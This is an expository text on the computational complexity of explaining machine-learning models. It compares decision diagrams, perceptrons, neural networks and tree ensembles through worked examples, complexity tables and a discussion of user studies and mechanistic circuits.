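How hard an explanation is to compute depends on the model as well as on the kind of explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability in terms of this dependence. It applies the method of the knowledge compilation map to families of models, such as decision trees or neural networks, instead of circuit languages. For a given question, one family is more c-interpretable (c for complexity) than another if the question is in a lower complexity class for the first family and is hard for a higher class for the second.

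They introduce their questions with the example of a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might learn a smallest set of changes that would have led to acceptance, such as better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the author might learn a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as that the paper was over 10 pages in a font below 11 points, which would have led to rejection whatever else it contained. The third kind of answer is a count, for example that the journal accepts only one in twenty of the papers that don't cite it.

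The paper compares three families of models with binary features: free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which include decision trees; perceptrons, which are single neurons with a step activation; and multilayer perceptrons, whose hidden neurons output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum.

| Question | FBDD | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
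| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k characteristics? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Do these characteristics settle the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The problems in the last column are hard because a multilayer perceptron can simulate any Boolean circuit. On inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes ¬x, and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes the "and" of n inputs. Any problem that is hard for formulas is therefore hard for these networks too.

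The results agree with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. FBDDs and perceptrons differ on two problems. Counting is easier for FBDDs, although it is #P-complete for perceptrons only when the weights have many digits, and even then a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons.

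### Why the shortest reason is easy for a perceptron and hard for a tree

The admissions rule E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) is also a perceptron. It admits an applicant exactly when

3E − F + G + W ≥ 3

Greg (E, ¬F, ¬G, W) scores 4, so his score can fall by 1 before the decision changes. If we stop fixing a feature, the worst case is that it takes the value that lowers the score most:

| Feature | Greg's value | Contributes now | Lowest possible | Loss if not fixed |
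|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A set of characteristics guarantees admission if the losses from all the other features add up to at most 1. With nothing fixed, the total loss is 5. Fixing E reduces it to 2, and also fixing F or W reduces it to 1. The shortest reasons are therefore (E, ¬F) and (E, W), as before. Each feature's loss is the same whatever else we fix, so fixing the k features with the largest losses always leaves the smallest total. To find out whether a reason of length k exists, we only have to test that set.

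In a decision tree, the value of fixing a feature depends on which others we have fixed. To prove that this makes the problem hard, Barceló and colleagues encode a graph problem in a tree. The graph problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether a directed graph without cycles has a dominating set of at most k vertices. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it has an arrow coming in from a vertex inside it.

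Each vertex has a feature, and the vertices are numbered so that all arrows point from lower to higher numbers. The tree tests the features from the highest number down until it finds a 0. It then tests the features of the vertices with arrows into that vertex, and answers yes if at least one of them is 1. It also answers yes if it never finds a 0. The instance to explain has every feature equal to 1.

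Suppose we fix the features of a set D at 1. If D is dominating, the answer is always yes, because the first 0 belongs to a vertex outside D, and some vertex in D has an arrow into it. If D is not dominating, some vertex v outside D has no arrow from D. We can set v and all lower-numbered vertices outside D to 0, and the higher-numbered ones to 1. The tree then stops at v, and the answer is no because every vertex with an arrow into v is 0. So a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when its vertices form a dominating set, and a shortest sufficient reason is a smallest dominating set. For the graph A → B → C, the tree returns the value of B if C is 0 and the value of A if C is 1, and the shortest reasons are (A, B) and (A, C).

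The tree can test its features in the same descending order on every path, which makes it an OBDD, so the problem stays hard even when the order is fixed. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) also finds that fixing the order makes none of the explanation problems it studies on decision trees easier.

A perceptron with small integer weights compiles into a small OBDD, on which counting is easy. Finding a shortest reason is easy from the weights but NP-hard for OBDDs in general. The weights and the OBDD represent the same function, so c-interpretability depends on how a function is written down. It is therefore worth keeping a single neuron's weights after compiling it.

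### Readable models that are hard to query

In 2021, Audemard and colleagues applied the same idea to seven families of models, using nine of the 14 questions Audemard, Koriche and Marquis listed in 2020. All nine are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, Boolean multilayer perceptrons and binarised networks.

One of the tractable questions for trees asks for a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which is an instance with the same decision that has 1s only where the original has them, and as few as possible. This is different from a shortest sufficient reason, so its tractability does not conflict with the NP-completeness in the first table.

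Decision lists fit least well with the idea that interpretability means queries are easy to compute. A decision list is a sequence of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome. For the admissions classifier, it could be: reject if the applicant failed the exam; otherwise admit if they have applied before; otherwise admit if they have good grades; otherwise admit if they have worked; otherwise reject. Most people would find this at least as readable as a tree. But any CNF can be written as a decision list with one rule per clause, which rejects any applicant who violates that clause, and a last rule that admits everyone else. Deciding whether the list ever admits anyone is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

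Audemard and colleagues suggest studying more restricted families, since the ones they compare can express every Boolean function and need too much data to learn in general. They mention decision lists whose rules have at most r conditions, but the construction above still covers 3-SAT when r = 3, so this restriction doesn't make the question easy.

Hardness results like these concern lists with very many rules. For a list of ten short rules, a computer can answer all nine questions by brute force, and a person can probably answer some of them by reading the list.

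### Explaining one decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked whether it is easier to explain a single decision or the whole model. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the decision for every instance. A decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. It contains exactly the features that can change the decision for at least one instance, so we can drop the others in any order. For the admissions rule, this set contains all four features.

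| Model | Shortest reason for one decision | Shortest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| FBDD | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptron | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | complete for the second level | coNP-complete |

For FBDDs and multilayer perceptrons the whole model is easier to explain, since there is only one candidate to find. Perceptrons go the other way, because it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever matters. Consider a neuron with inputs A, B, C and X that fires if

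6A + 10B + 15C + X ≥ 20

X matters only if the other three terms add up to 19. Their possible sums are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31, so X never matters. With a threshold of 17, it would matter when A and B are 1 and C is 0. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits.

The difficulty comes partly from the features being binary. If A, B and C could take any value between 0 and 1, their terms could add up to any number between 0 and 31, and X would matter for both thresholds. Similarly, *Additive Models Explained* reports that for models that add up one function per feature, deciding whether a feature is redundant is strictly easier when the inputs are continuous than when they are discrete. It finds no such difference for decision trees, tree ensembles or neural networks.

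A global reason that must hold without exception is often useless, because it tends to include almost every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore studied a probabilistic version, which scores a set of features by the chance that two random instances get the same decision, given that they agree on those features. For the admissions rule, if all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally likely, the score is about 0.51 with no features fixed and 57/64, or about 0.89, with only the exam (E) fixed. At a threshold of 0.85, the exam alone is a global reason.

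Unlike the probabilistic reasons for single decisions, these can be found by dropping features one at a time, because fixing another feature never lowers the global score. For a single decision, fixing another feature can weaken the guarantee, as fixing Greg's poor grades does. In a group where a share p gets a yes, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more feature splits the group into two, whose shares average to p. The function p² + (1 − p)² is convex, so its average over the two groups is at least its value at p.

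For decision trees, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a minimal global reason, although finding a minimal reason for a single decision is NP-hard. If the instances come from a fixed table of data, the method works for any model, including neural networks, and the smallest global reason can be approximated to within a constant factor, but the guarantee covers only the rows of the table. For example, 20 of 60 features might be enough to tell apart all the rows in a table of 1,000 applicants. Any set of features that does this gets the maximum score of 1, because each row then agrees only with itself, however the model treats applicants outside the table.

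### Ensembles, and what makes them hard

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine simpler ones by voting. If the number of trees is unlimited, the four questions in the first table are as hard for tree ensembles as for multilayer perceptrons, even if every tree is tiny. Limiting the number of trees helps much more than limiting their size.

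The reason is that k trees can be compiled into a d-DNNF with one term for each combination of leaves, one leaf per tree, that has compatible paths and leads to a yes. No two terms are true together, because every instance reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. If each tree has m leaves, there are at most mᵏ terms. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million, while 100 trees with 8 leaves each allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The paper accordingly advises people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Finding the shortest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree.

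Two perceptrons are enough to make an ensemble hard to explain. For example, one perceptron might output 1 when 6A + 10B + 15C is at least 21, and the other when it is at most 21. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both do, the sum must be exactly 21, so deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is again the subset-sum problem. With five perceptrons, finding a shortest reason rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. These results also depend on large weights. If the weights are small integers, an OBDD can keep track of two running sums at once.

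The bound mᵏ is polynomial for any fixed k, but its degree grows with k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on k and the degree of the polynomial part is the same for every k. Bassan and colleagues show that most of their questions about tree ensembles are not fixed-parameter tractable unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. Theorists generally assume that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

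Barceló and colleagues used similar tools to compare shallow and deep neural networks, which ordinary complexity classes can't distinguish. Under an assumption of the same kind, and for weights with few digits, finding a small set of changes that alters the decision is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows that small explanations can be hard to find for rule-based models too. For decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules, finding at most k changes that alter the decision is W[2]-hard, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

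### Cheap for a computer, readable for a person

In 2002, Darwiche and Marquis distinguished their target languages, which are not meant to be read, from representation languages such as CNF, which people are expected to read and write. They added that the most powerful target languages are not suitable for people to interpret directly. A d-DNNF with a million wires scores well on every test of c-interpretability that uses counting, but nobody could learn anything by looking at it, and a person would see only the answers to queries.

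Those answers can also be too long, since a polynomial-time algorithm for sufficient reasons may return one with 40 characteristics. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations, and explanations that repeated variables, made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) notes that people struggle to follow a decision from rules that are too large or full of distracting details, and that they prefer simple, contrastive explanations to complete traces. These findings favour short necessary reasons, which are also the easier kind to compute on compiled circuits.

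The evidence that such explanations help people is mixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite three studies in which conditions of this kind helped people predict a model's output better than additive scores did. One of these studies introduced Anchors, the sampling method that approximates sufficient reasons. But in the user studies in the 2025 survey, rule-based explanations persuaded people to rely on a model even when it was wrong, and explanations of individual predictions did not improve people's performance on a task significantly more than the model's confidence scores did.

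There seems to be no study in which people used exact sufficient or necessary reasons from a compiled classifier. Exactness might matter less to them than length or familiarity. The three white pixels that make a network classify an image as a zero are an exact and very short explanation, but they don't look like a zero to people.

Barceló and colleagues accept much of this. They regard interpretability as partly subjective and don't claim to have found the right notion of it, and they note that their comparisons depend on the choice of questions and on worst-case analysis.

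### Hard questions and fast solvers

Explaining a model is often easier in practice than the worst-case results in the tables suggest. Modern satisfiability solvers handle many large problems quickly, and Calautti and colleagues write that these solvers have proved very efficient at computing explanations, including for coNP-complete problems. For tree ensembles, Bassan, Amir and colleagues list explanation methods that use satisfiability solvers, solvers that also optimise, and integer programming. None of these methods requires compiling the ensemble first.

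The complexity classes are still a useful guide to how much work a solver has to do. Checking whether a given set of features settles a neural network's decision is coNP-complete, so one solver call is enough. Finding one sufficient reason takes one call per feature, and so does finding the minimal global reason. Finding a shortest sufficient reason for a network's decision is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and may take exponentially many calls. Each call may also be slow if the network is large.

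*ExplAIner* (2026) builds this view into a query language for explanations. Each kind of explanation is a fixed formula, and its difficulty is measured by how the running time grows with the size of the model and the instance. The paper treats polynomial time as desirable but argues that a useful language should also allow some harder queries in a controlled way, because many explanation tasks are inherently demanding. By that argument, a family of models can be worth explaining even if it fails most of the tests in this section.

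### Compiled circuits and the circuits inside a network

In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, a "circuit" is a set of a network's components that are responsible for a particular behaviour. A compiled circuit instead reproduces the network's output on every input but contains no information about the components that produced it.

The two small networks that computed "at least two of A, B and C", one with hidden neurons and one without, give the same smallest OBDD when compiled with the same variable order. Nobody could tell from the OBDD which network it came from, but a mechanistic account would have to describe the two networks differently.

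Researchers usually find mechanistic circuits with heuristics, and a circuit that matches the network on the inputs they tested may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its methods also guarantee that the agreement holds when the activations of other components change, and that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. On vision models, its circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by standard methods.

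One can also compile each neuron separately and connect the resulting circuits as in the network. The combined circuit keeps the network's internal structure, but neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so it is generally not decomposable and the fast query algorithms no longer work on it.
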